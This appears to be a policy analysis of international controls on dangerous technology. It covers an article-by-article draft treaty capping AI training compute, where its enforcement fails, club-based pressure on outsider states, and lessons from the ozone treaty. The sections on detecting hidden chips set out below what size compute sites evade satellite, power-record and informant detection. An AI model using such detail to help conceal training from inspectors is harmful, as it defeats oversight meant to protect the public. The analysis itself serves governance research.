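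AI makes dangerous sequences harder to recognize, since software that looks for known pathogens may miss a sequence that a model has redesigned. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that some redesigned proteins got past suppliers' software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that the designs would have been dangerous, and the software's developers had sent out fixes before it was published. Screening therefore needs constant maintenance, and a supplier that installed its software two years ago and never updated it may be protecting very little. The article proposes that India provide this maintenance cheaply to laboratories in poorer countries.

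Monrad and colleagues concede that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. They are already looking for other biological chokepoints, such as contract research companies, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. Automated laboratories may be the most important of these. If a lack of skill holds most people back, a laboratory that sells skilled work to strangers provides the scarcer input, and there are still few enough of these laboratories to license.

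## Draft the agreement among the few and find where its enforcement fails

The scarce input for advanced AI is chips, and perhaps only two states matter most. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such an agreement article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which their text defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An assessor who doubts that danger can still learn from the draft, because a treaty against any capability that needs large training runs would require much the same mechanisms.

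### Who has to join first

The draft starts with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to spread to nearly every country, and it offers those that join access to AI chips. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits its inspectors through an arrangement with the United States, and the draft suggests doing the same for this agreement.

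The two founders form an Executive Council, which can add members later. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

Under Barrett's assumptions, two states can always sustain an agreement if they gain more from restraint than they give up, so the number of founders is not the main obstacle. Much depends on what the two governments believe. If both thought that a superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone, they would face a weakest-link problem, and each would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If each thought that the winner of the race would gain a lasting advantage, they would face a prisoner's dilemma with an enormous prize. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

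A council of two also cannot discipline its own members. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, require unanimous agreement, so either founder could block one on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each founder gather its own intelligence and place inspectors in the other's declared facilities. Blocking an inspection would also alarm the other founder, whose main remaining threat would be to leave the agreement and start training again.

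### What the draft forbids

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

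The draft's ban is strict enough that it would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute it uses, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the compute limit low to allow for that uncertainty and for better algorithms.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and published the weights of many of them. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop people from greatly improving these existing models, but people could still use whatever dangerous abilities the models already have.

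A developer whose run needs approval must show its code and data to the technical body and estimate the compute the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. At a speed that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, a legal cluster of this size would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

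Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. According to the draft's commentary, clusters of 100,000 chips would be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. It is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 would be to find, and those below 100 are expected to be difficult. Enforcing the limit would therefore depend mostly on owners obeying the law, and on sales records and informants to expose those who don't.

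### How the limits would change

These limits would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years. In just over four years, the threshold for the ban would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² FLOP, where monitoring now begins.

The head of the technical body can change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either founder can therefore restore the old, higher limit by withholding its approval. This is a serious weakness because the limits have to keep falling. A safer rule would cut the limits automatically each year unless both founders voted to keep them.

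### Higher limits are easier to enforce

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft's limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Two of these also limit the speed of a computing cluster. The table converts speeds to H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the peak speed the draft uses.

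| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring of clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

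The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. By Epoch AI's estimates, a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every model discussed so far, including Grok 4, while a ban at 10²⁵ would have stopped GPT-4. Algorithmic progress would close the thousandfold gap in a little over six years at threefold a year, or in just under four at sixfold.

High limits are easier to verify. Performing 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days takes well over 100,000 H100s, which are hard to hide, while 10²⁴ FLOP takes little more than a hundred. The proposal with the lowest limit, which leaves the most room for error about what is dangerous, is therefore also the hardest to verify.

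### Three tasks for the enforcers

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the level of required compute below which a measure stops working.

**Enforcing the agreement on monitored chips** should remain possible as the limits fall. Inspectors can watch a declared facility with cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of its work to check that the operator described it truthfully. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training. If doubt remains, the enforcers can cut the power. Lower limits raise the cost of monitoring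 by adding facilities, but they don't make each chip harder to watch.

**Tracking new chips** relies on the few companies that make them and their most important parts. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and if a factory refuses them, governments can halt its production. Smuggling gets easier when a project needs fewer chips. A secret factory might also eventually become practical if a dangerous model could run on simpler chips. But a factory is larger than the computing site it would supply, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcers to lose track of hidden computing sites before hidden factories.

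Enforcement fails at finding hidden chips. In principle, enforcers have to find them only once, when the agreement begins, since no new chips should escape after that. But Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Many of the rest probably belong to ordinary companies that further work would identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

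The eight proposals they reviewed mostly address the first task. That is understandable, since engineers can design a better camera or a more secure chip, but inspectors can't install a camera in a building they don't know about.

### Why small sites disappear

A computing site turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is what gives it away from above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside |
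|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, far too big for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Sites of about 10 megawatts or more are therefore mostly detectable, at least when nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly gets much harder. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a small building stands out. But a hundred chips can be cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioning found in 43 per cent of commercial buildings.

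Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check each one, although they would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Informants are less help too, because a small site employs few people who might talk.

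The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it comes largely from one test of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, but four misses are too few to establish where detection stops. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Deliberate concealment, however, would make sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

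Their analysis also leaves out obstacles that might stop enforcement sooner. It covers only specialised AI chips, so a project that used gaming cards would fall outside it. It does not cover legal or commercial resistance, how the United States and China would check each other's police work, or what anyone would do after finding a violation. Even if satellites can find a site, its government may refuse to let inspectors in.

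### How long until a hidden site is enough?

Neither paper estimates when a capability would slip below the breaking point, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If 16 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in a week, 10,000 of them perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The requirement then has to fall by a factor of 11 before a site of 10,000 H100s can reach it:

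**years = log(11) / log(yearly gain from algorithms)**

| Yearly gain | 10,000 H100s for 100 days | 10,000 H100s for a year | 1,000 H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.2 years | 1.0 year | 4.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.35 years | 0.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 1.7 years |

A treaty that took two years to negotiate could therefore come into force just as its inspectors lost the ability to find violations. The upper rows are more relevant here, because followers would have no new leaders to copy under a ban. The calculation also assumes that the chips run at the draft's optimistic speed. At the 400 trillion operations a second used earlier for the Grok 4 estimate, the times in the first column become 3.1, 1.9 and 1.2 years.

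Successful concealment would leave much less time. A hidden site of 100,000 H100s could perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so at threefold progress it would be ready in about five weeks.

If enforcers tracked every new chip, hidden chips would wear out without being replaced, but probably too slowly to matter. Even if half of them had failed after four years, threefold annual progress would have made each surviving chip 81 times as useful.

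Even after the breaking point, the capability would be too expensive for most actors. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost over $300 million, excluding the building and staff. The suspects would be governments and large companies, many of them already under some intelligence surveillance. Far more actors could afford a site of 1,000 chips, at about $31 million, and the last column of the table shows when 1,000 chips would be enough. An assessor should therefore estimate separately when hidden sites become possible and how many actors could afford one by then.

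### Can anyone police research?

The draft would slow algorithmic progress by forbidding research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into spreading a training run across scattered sites. It would also restrict work on better chips, because a more efficient chip does the same work with less power, which makes it easier to hide. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

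If these limits cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5 times, the 2.2 years in the table would become almost six. No other measure in the draft could extend that time as much. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans for future work, so 1.5 is only an illustration.

Progress also comes unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. One secret discovery of that size would use up nearly five of the six years, and inspectors might not learn of it until someone had used it.

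One argument for policing research is that few people do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview that many people, track where they work, place auditors with their employers, and give whistleblowers protection and asylum. Most researchers would also obey the law, and the rest would struggle to build on each other's work without journals, conferences or legal employers.

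Such rules have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped its weapons scientists find peaceful work. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues offer these as evidence that governments and scientists will accept such rules, but say that a precedent does not prove that a rule works. The scarcity of fissile material also reinforced nuclear secrecy.

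There are many more possible researchers than leading ones. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. They expect an intelligence agency to notice a large secret project, but admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The draft allows anyone to own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, which is plenty for testing an idea on a small model.

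A government would also have to decide where forbidden research begins, which is hard because a method that trains a medical model with half the data might do the same for a general one. The draft gives these decisions to a division of the technical body, which could block useful work or miss an advance as important as the transformer. Courts may also object to keeping research secret. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a publication from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

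The greatest difficulty may be AI that does research. A register of 5,000 people is little use if a model can do their work on chips that are officially used only to answer questions. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to matter here, and based the draft on controlling training alone. That judgement is over a year old, so an assessor should check it before relying on anything else in the draft. If it no longer holds, inspectors would have to monitor what models are doing as well as what developers are training, which is harder and much more intrusive.

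Research limits are therefore more useful for gaining time than as a permanent solution. They could probably slow the large, well-funded projects that produce most progress today. They would be much less effective against a small group with a good idea, and such a group becomes more dangerous as the compute it needs falls.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments that would have to go first, have begun to talk about AI. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz,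 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The agenda is modest. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, also quotes him as saying that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round would be on 27 November.

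Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that when asked what they might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. He also told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

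The meeting's most specific result was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. It is known mainly from Bessent's account the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits how armed forces use AI but not what anyone may train, so it would not reduce the number of capable actors. Bessent didn't say how either side would check compliance.

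The two governments do not discuss a limit on training, a register of chips or inspections in any of these accounts. This is consistent with the draft, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds limits later. An incident channel and shared testing methods fit that first stage. At the pace of the last few months, though, the two governments would take years to reach the later stages, and the table above suggests that they may have only one or two years before hidden sites become a serious problem.

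Chip policy is making a later agreement harder in one respect. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own supply chain. He thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have a second supply chain to monitor, and the United States will no longer be able to offer chips in exchange for admitting inspectors.

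## Choose how a club can bind states that stay outside it

An agreement on AI between the United States and China would eventually have to cover nearly every other country, but under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* the two founders cannot bind a state without its consent. A treaty rule can bind outsiders once it becomes customary law, a practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. But custom usually takes years to form, and catastrophic capability gets cheaper in the meantime.

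The founders cannot force a signature either. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in breach of the United Nations Charter (the text is reproduced by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states). The states that negotiated the convention left economic pressure out of that article and condemned it in a separate declaration. A club can therefore make it more expensive for states to stay outside, but it cannot oblige them to join.

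### Pressure without consent

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing supply | Members stop selling an input, so the outsider pays more, waits longer or goes without | A supplier outside the club can fill the order |
| Restricting trade | Members tax or ban the outsider's exports, so it loses income for as long as it stays out | It can do the same to them |
| Conditional market access | Members admit foreign firms only if they follow the club's rule, so firms comply to keep their customers | Firms that sell only at home lose nothing |
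| Blacklisting | Members forbid their own people to deal with a named firm, and cautious banks and suppliers elsewhere drop it too | The firm can trade under another name |
| Applying domestic law abroad | A member attaches rules to its goods or technology that still apply after export, as American rules do to some chips made abroad with American tools | The other government can forbid its firms to obey |
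| Offering benefits | Members share technology, aid or protection with states that join, so staying out means going without | Members have to pay, and may quarrel over shares |

Three of these tools (conditional access, blacklists and domestic law) mostly work on companies. For example, the DNA-screening bill in the US Senate would make a Chinese supplier with American customers screen its orders whether or not the Chinese government agreed.

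Refusing supply raises the price of the capability itself, an advantage that the other tools often lack. In the earlier example, a state valued the capability at 10 and could build it for 5.5, so it gave up 4.5 by abstaining. If the club's refusal to sell raised the price to 8, the state would give up only 2.

Money is a risky benefit to offer because members can fight over how to divide it. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), a study of cooperation on cutting emissions, gives the example of three regions that gain 300 from an agreement and divide it by majority vote. If they start with 100 each, two of them could vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then win one of them back with a better offer, and any new division could be outvoted in the same way. Giving every member the same access to a technology leaves less to fight over.

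### The two conditions for a penalty to work

A penalty brings a state into the club only if it exceeds what the state gains by staying out. In the example with nine states, *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 4.5. If *k* states abstain, an outsider gets *k*. If it joined, it would get −4.5 + (*k* + 1) = *k* − 3.5. Staying out is therefore worth 3.5 more than joining, however large the club is, so a penalty of 4 would bring in all four outsiders but a penalty of 3 would bring in none.

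The required penalty rises as the capability gets cheaper. If the price of building fell from 5.5 to 3.5, *c* would rise to 6.5 and staying out would be worth 5.5 more than joining. A penalty of 4 would then no longer be enough, even if the club and its trade with outsiders had not changed.

The members must also prefer imposing the penalty to waiving it. Suppose that each of the five members loses 0.2 per round for every outsider it penalises. With four outsiders, each member loses 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 it gains from the agreement. The members would keep penalising only if they expected the outsiders to join soon, and an outsider that doubted they would persist would wait. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* makes a similar point about real governments, which would have to agree that pressing outsiders to join was worth losing some trade.

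In Barrett's repeated game, the only way to punish a defector was to stop abstaining, which also hurt the punishers. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty. An external penalty acts through a separate relationship, such as trade, and can even profit the states that impose it. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) explains that when a large importer taxes foreign goods, it buys fewer of them, which pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. The tax also prevents some worthwhile trade. That loss grows with the square of the tariff, while the gain grows only in proportion to it, so a low tariff leaves the importer better off, although the world loses overall.

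Refusing to sell chips gives the seller no such advantage. The club's own companies lose sales from the first day, so members will find a sales ban harder to keep up than a low tariff.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus tested this idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Club members had to keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide emissions at or above a target, and they put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

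| Target carbon price | No tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | No region joins | All join at about 2 per cent or more |
| $50 | No region joins | The club achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains at 5 per cent or more |
| $100 | No region joins | Some stay out even at 10 per cent |

He also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no such penalties. That coalition fell apart in every simulation.

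A worked example for the United States shows where the incentive comes from. It assumes that the carbon price is $25 and that all the other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains by taxing countries still outside the club. Another $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the club's tariffs on its own exports. The gain from taxing outsiders disappears once everyone has joined. Only the threat of exclusion then keeps members in, and in the model it is enough. With every other region inside and a tariff of only 2 per cent, leaving would cost the United States about $10 billion a year.

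The club fails at a target of $100 because restraint becomes much more expensive while the penalty for staying out stays the same. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would have to raise its own carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join at a $25 target, and from $10 to $100 to join at a $100 target. With medium tariffs, so many regions stay out at $100 that the average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target. A club against a dangerous capability could make the same mistake, since a strict limit that few states accept may prevent less than a looser one that nearly all accept.

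Nordhaus proposes taxing all imports from non-members, not just those whose production causes emissions. Most emissions come from things that countries don't export, such as electricity, so a tax on the carbon in traded goods hardly affects them. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, calculate that adding the best possible carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4 per cent of the further cut in emissions that full cooperation would bring. Similarly, a tariff on AI products would do little to deter a state that wanted a dangerous model for its own army.

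A few holdouts also matter relatively little for climate change, because each region's emissions add a little to the damage. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, and he warns that one would raise different design problems. His results are therefore better evidence that penalties can bring in most states than that they can bring in all of them.

### What happens when outsiders retaliate

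The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate against the tariffs. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the states facing the tariffs would have to accept the amendment, so the plan would still depend on their consent.

Hagen and Schneider drop this assumption. In their model, retaliation by outsiders makes a club of any size less stable than it would be if they accepted the tariffs. But compared with having no tariffs, tariffs met with retaliation weaken a small club and strengthen a large one. If there are *N* identical states, the dividing line is (*N* + 1)/2 members, which is five when there are nine states. Each member of a club of five is in a trade war with the four outsiders. If it left, it would be in one with the four remaining members instead, so the tariffs give it no reason to stay or leave. Leaving a smaller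 club would mean fewer opponents, and leaving a larger one would mean more.

The nine-state example shows how much harder retaliation makes recruitment. Suppose a trade war between two states costs each of them the same amount per round. An outsider facing a club of five is in five trade wars. Joining ends those five but starts three new ones with the remaining outsiders, so it reduces the total by only two. The table shows how much each trade war must cost before an outsider would give up the 3.5 it gains by staying out.

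| Members already in the club | Cost needed if outsiders don't retaliate | Cost needed if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Each of the five founders would lose 1.75 a round per trade war, or 7 a round from fighting four outsiders, for an agreement worth 0.5 to it. If the outsiders gave in, each founder would gain an extra 4 a round, so a short trade war could leave the founders better off, but a long one would not. Adding one or two founders before making the threat would greatly reduce what each founder loses by carrying it out.

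Hagen and Schneider also simulated 15 regions of different sizes. When outsiders could retaliate, penalties helped hold a club together only if its members produced well over half of the world's output. In their 2011 data, Europe and the United States together produced 48 per cent, and China brought the total to 59 per cent. In most of the simulations, a club that was stable without penalties collapsed when they were added.

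Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more optimistic, even though outsiders retaliate in their model too. They looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join:

| Founders | Highest carbon price | Fall in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

Full cooperation would cut emissions by 41 per cent. When the European Union and the United States are the founders, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join first. Each new member puts more pressure on the rest, and Australia and India join last.

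The two papers differ partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that founders follow the rules and check only that they end up better off than before the club existed. Hagen and Schneider let any member leave, including a founder during a trade war. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also let members choose the tariffs that benefit them most, while Hagen and Schneider fix a single rate of up to 10 per cent. An assessor should therefore first ask whether the founding governments would stay in the club through an expensive year or two. If they would, a club can start with less than half of the world economy.

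### When joining is the lesser evil

States that join a club voluntarily may still be worse off than if it had never formed. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber attributes this to what he calls go-it-alone power. Some states would benefit from a new arrangement even if the others refused to take part, so they can go ahead without them. The others can then no longer keep things as they were, and joining may be less bad for them than staying out. Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

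One of the nine states could be in this position if it cared less about safety than the rest. Suppose each state's restraint is worth 0.3 to it instead of 1. With no agreement, it gets 0. If all nine abstain, it gets 9 × 0.3 − 4.5, or −1.8. If it alone stays out, it gets 2.4 minus the penalty, so it will join if the penalty is above 4.2. Its signature would be legally voluntary, but the treaty would leave it worse off than no agreement.

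A club need not cause such losses. In Nordhaus's model, every region would prefer a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no club, because each gains from the others' cuts. Across all his combinations of carbon price and tariff, a region ended up worse off than with no cooperation in about 12 per cent of cases. The losers were most often South Africa or the group he calls Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon.

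In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance accepts that the book offers new insight into why states join but disputes its account of why international institutions have multiplied. An assessor needs only the narrower claim that a long list of members does not prove that all of them wanted the agreement.

Reluctant members can challenge the rules later, when a new government or a shift in power gives them the chance. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, argues that many institutions have loose terms for this reason, since a member that can soften or reinterpret its duties has less reason to revolt. Loose terms suit trade and monetary agreements better than a ban on a capability with which one defector can cause a catastrophe. A club could be flexible about deadlines, costs and how inspectors behave,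 but it could not let an unhappy member reinterpret the ban.

### Is it fair to pressure outsiders?

Critics can object that a club lets a few powerful states write rules and then punish governments that had no part in writing them. The objection is stronger when the founders already have the capability they restrict. If the United States and China banned large training runs but kept the models they had already trained, the ban would do the most harm to countries that had hoped to catch up.

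One reply is that any state may join on the terms the members accept for themselves. This helps only if outsiders can meet those terms, and the same rule can burden some countries much more than others. In Nordhaus's simulations with penalties, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases and South Africa in only 45 per cent. He would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose. But an exemption is unsafe when one defector is enough to cause the catastrophe, so members would do better to pay for poor countries to comply.

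Published criteria also help, because a government that knows exactly what would end the penalty can weigh whether to comply, and members find it harder to use the club as a pretext for protecting their own industries. Because of that danger, Nordhaus would link the trading system to a climate agreement only if the benefits clearly justified the risk to open trade. But exact criteria can also help evaders. If a company knows that inspectors ignore clusters of up to 16 chips, for example, it can build many clusters of that size.

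Members can also give outside states a say in the rules that affect them. They could let these states comment on drafts, appeal to an independent panel and elect some of the people who run inspections. Giving every state a veto would make the club as slow as any treaty open to all, but these more limited rights take little power from the founders. They might still help the club considerably, because governments that consider the rules fair have less reason to retaliate or to help one another evade them.

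### Defectors that no trade penalty moves

A club can take away no more than an outsider gains from dealing with its members. If a government believes that only the capability protects it from invasion or overthrow, it may value the capability above its entire foreign trade. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb although it was poor and had few allies. A promise of protection, like those the United States gives its allies, may do more than a tariff to persuade a state that fears attack. But the state has to trust whoever makes the promise, which is least likely when the club's own members are the threat.

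Some states are too large to coerce. Böhringer and Rutherford, cited by Hagen and Schneider, found that the United States had so much power in world markets that even a trade war was not a credible threat for bringing it back into the Paris climate agreement. A club that needs the United States or China therefore has to persuade them to be founders.

Trade penalties do not directly affect people who act independently of any state. A tariff gives a government a reason to police its own laboratories, but the government must also be able to find the dangerous ones. If it is too weak to find them, losing trade makes it poorer and probably weaker still, so equipment and training would help more than punishment. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, may also live in a member state that obeys every rule.

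## Judge a club by the record of earlier ones

In theory, a club can change what outsiders do if they lose enough by staying out and the members are willing to keep up the pressure. Governments have tried this against ozone-destroying chemicals, money laundering, the spread of nuclear weapons and China's access to AI chips. In each case, an assessor needs to know who was outside, what they lost by being excluded, what changed, how people got around the rules, and what else could explain the result.

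### The ozone treaty

Governments negotiated the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two dozen countries signed at first, but China and India, which expected to need many refrigerators, stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The original version of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty coming into force, and the amended version sets the date at 1 January 1990. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then stop importing those products from non-members.

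The treaty's accounting discouraged exports to non-members. It counted a member's consumption as production plus imports, minus exports. But from 1993, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Suppose a country with a limit of 80 tonnes made 100 and exported 30. Its consumption would be 70 if the buyer was a member, but 100 if it wasn't, which would break the limit.

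A state could escape these penalties without joining the treaty. According to an official memo from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-members would be exempt if they reported full compliance and supplied data by 31 March 1993. A government that disliked the treaty for political reasons could therefore avoid the penalties by complying with its terms.

Exclusion hurt some outsiders far more than others. A small country that imported its CFCs would lose most of its suppliers, because nearly all the large producers were in member states. China and India could make their own, so they stood to lose mainly export sales of products such as refrigerators.

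Two other changes made joining more attractive. In June 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so every country lost less by giving up CFCs. The companies selling the substitutes had a commercial reason to want CFCs banned everywhere.

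The import ban began only six months before the members agreed on the fund, so we can't tell their effects apart by timing. The fund probably mattered more to China and India, which had asked for such help and had less to fear from the ban. The ban probably mattered more to small importers. Neither would probably have brought in nearly everyone if substitutes had remained expensive. As Barrett pointed out, industrial countries wanted to stop using CFCs whatever others did, so the club never had to keep reluctant founders from leaving.

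Most of the known evasion of the Montreal Protocol took place within member countries. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into rich countries from developing ones, where production was still legal. Members must now license all imports and exports of the chemicals it controls, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. In the 2010s, scientists measuring the air found an unreported increase in emissions of one CFC and traced much of it to the east of China, a country that had been a member for over twenty years.

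UNEP also lists a decision on whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Members never imposed such a ban. Customs officers would have struggled to enforce one because the finished goods hold no trace of the chemicals. A ban on products made with a forbidden AI model would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 together with the European Commission and eight other governments. It has no power to fine anyone, but three times a year it publishes a grey list of countries that have serious weaknesses and are working to fix them, and a black list of those that aren't cooperating. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries and the black list had only Iran and North Korea.

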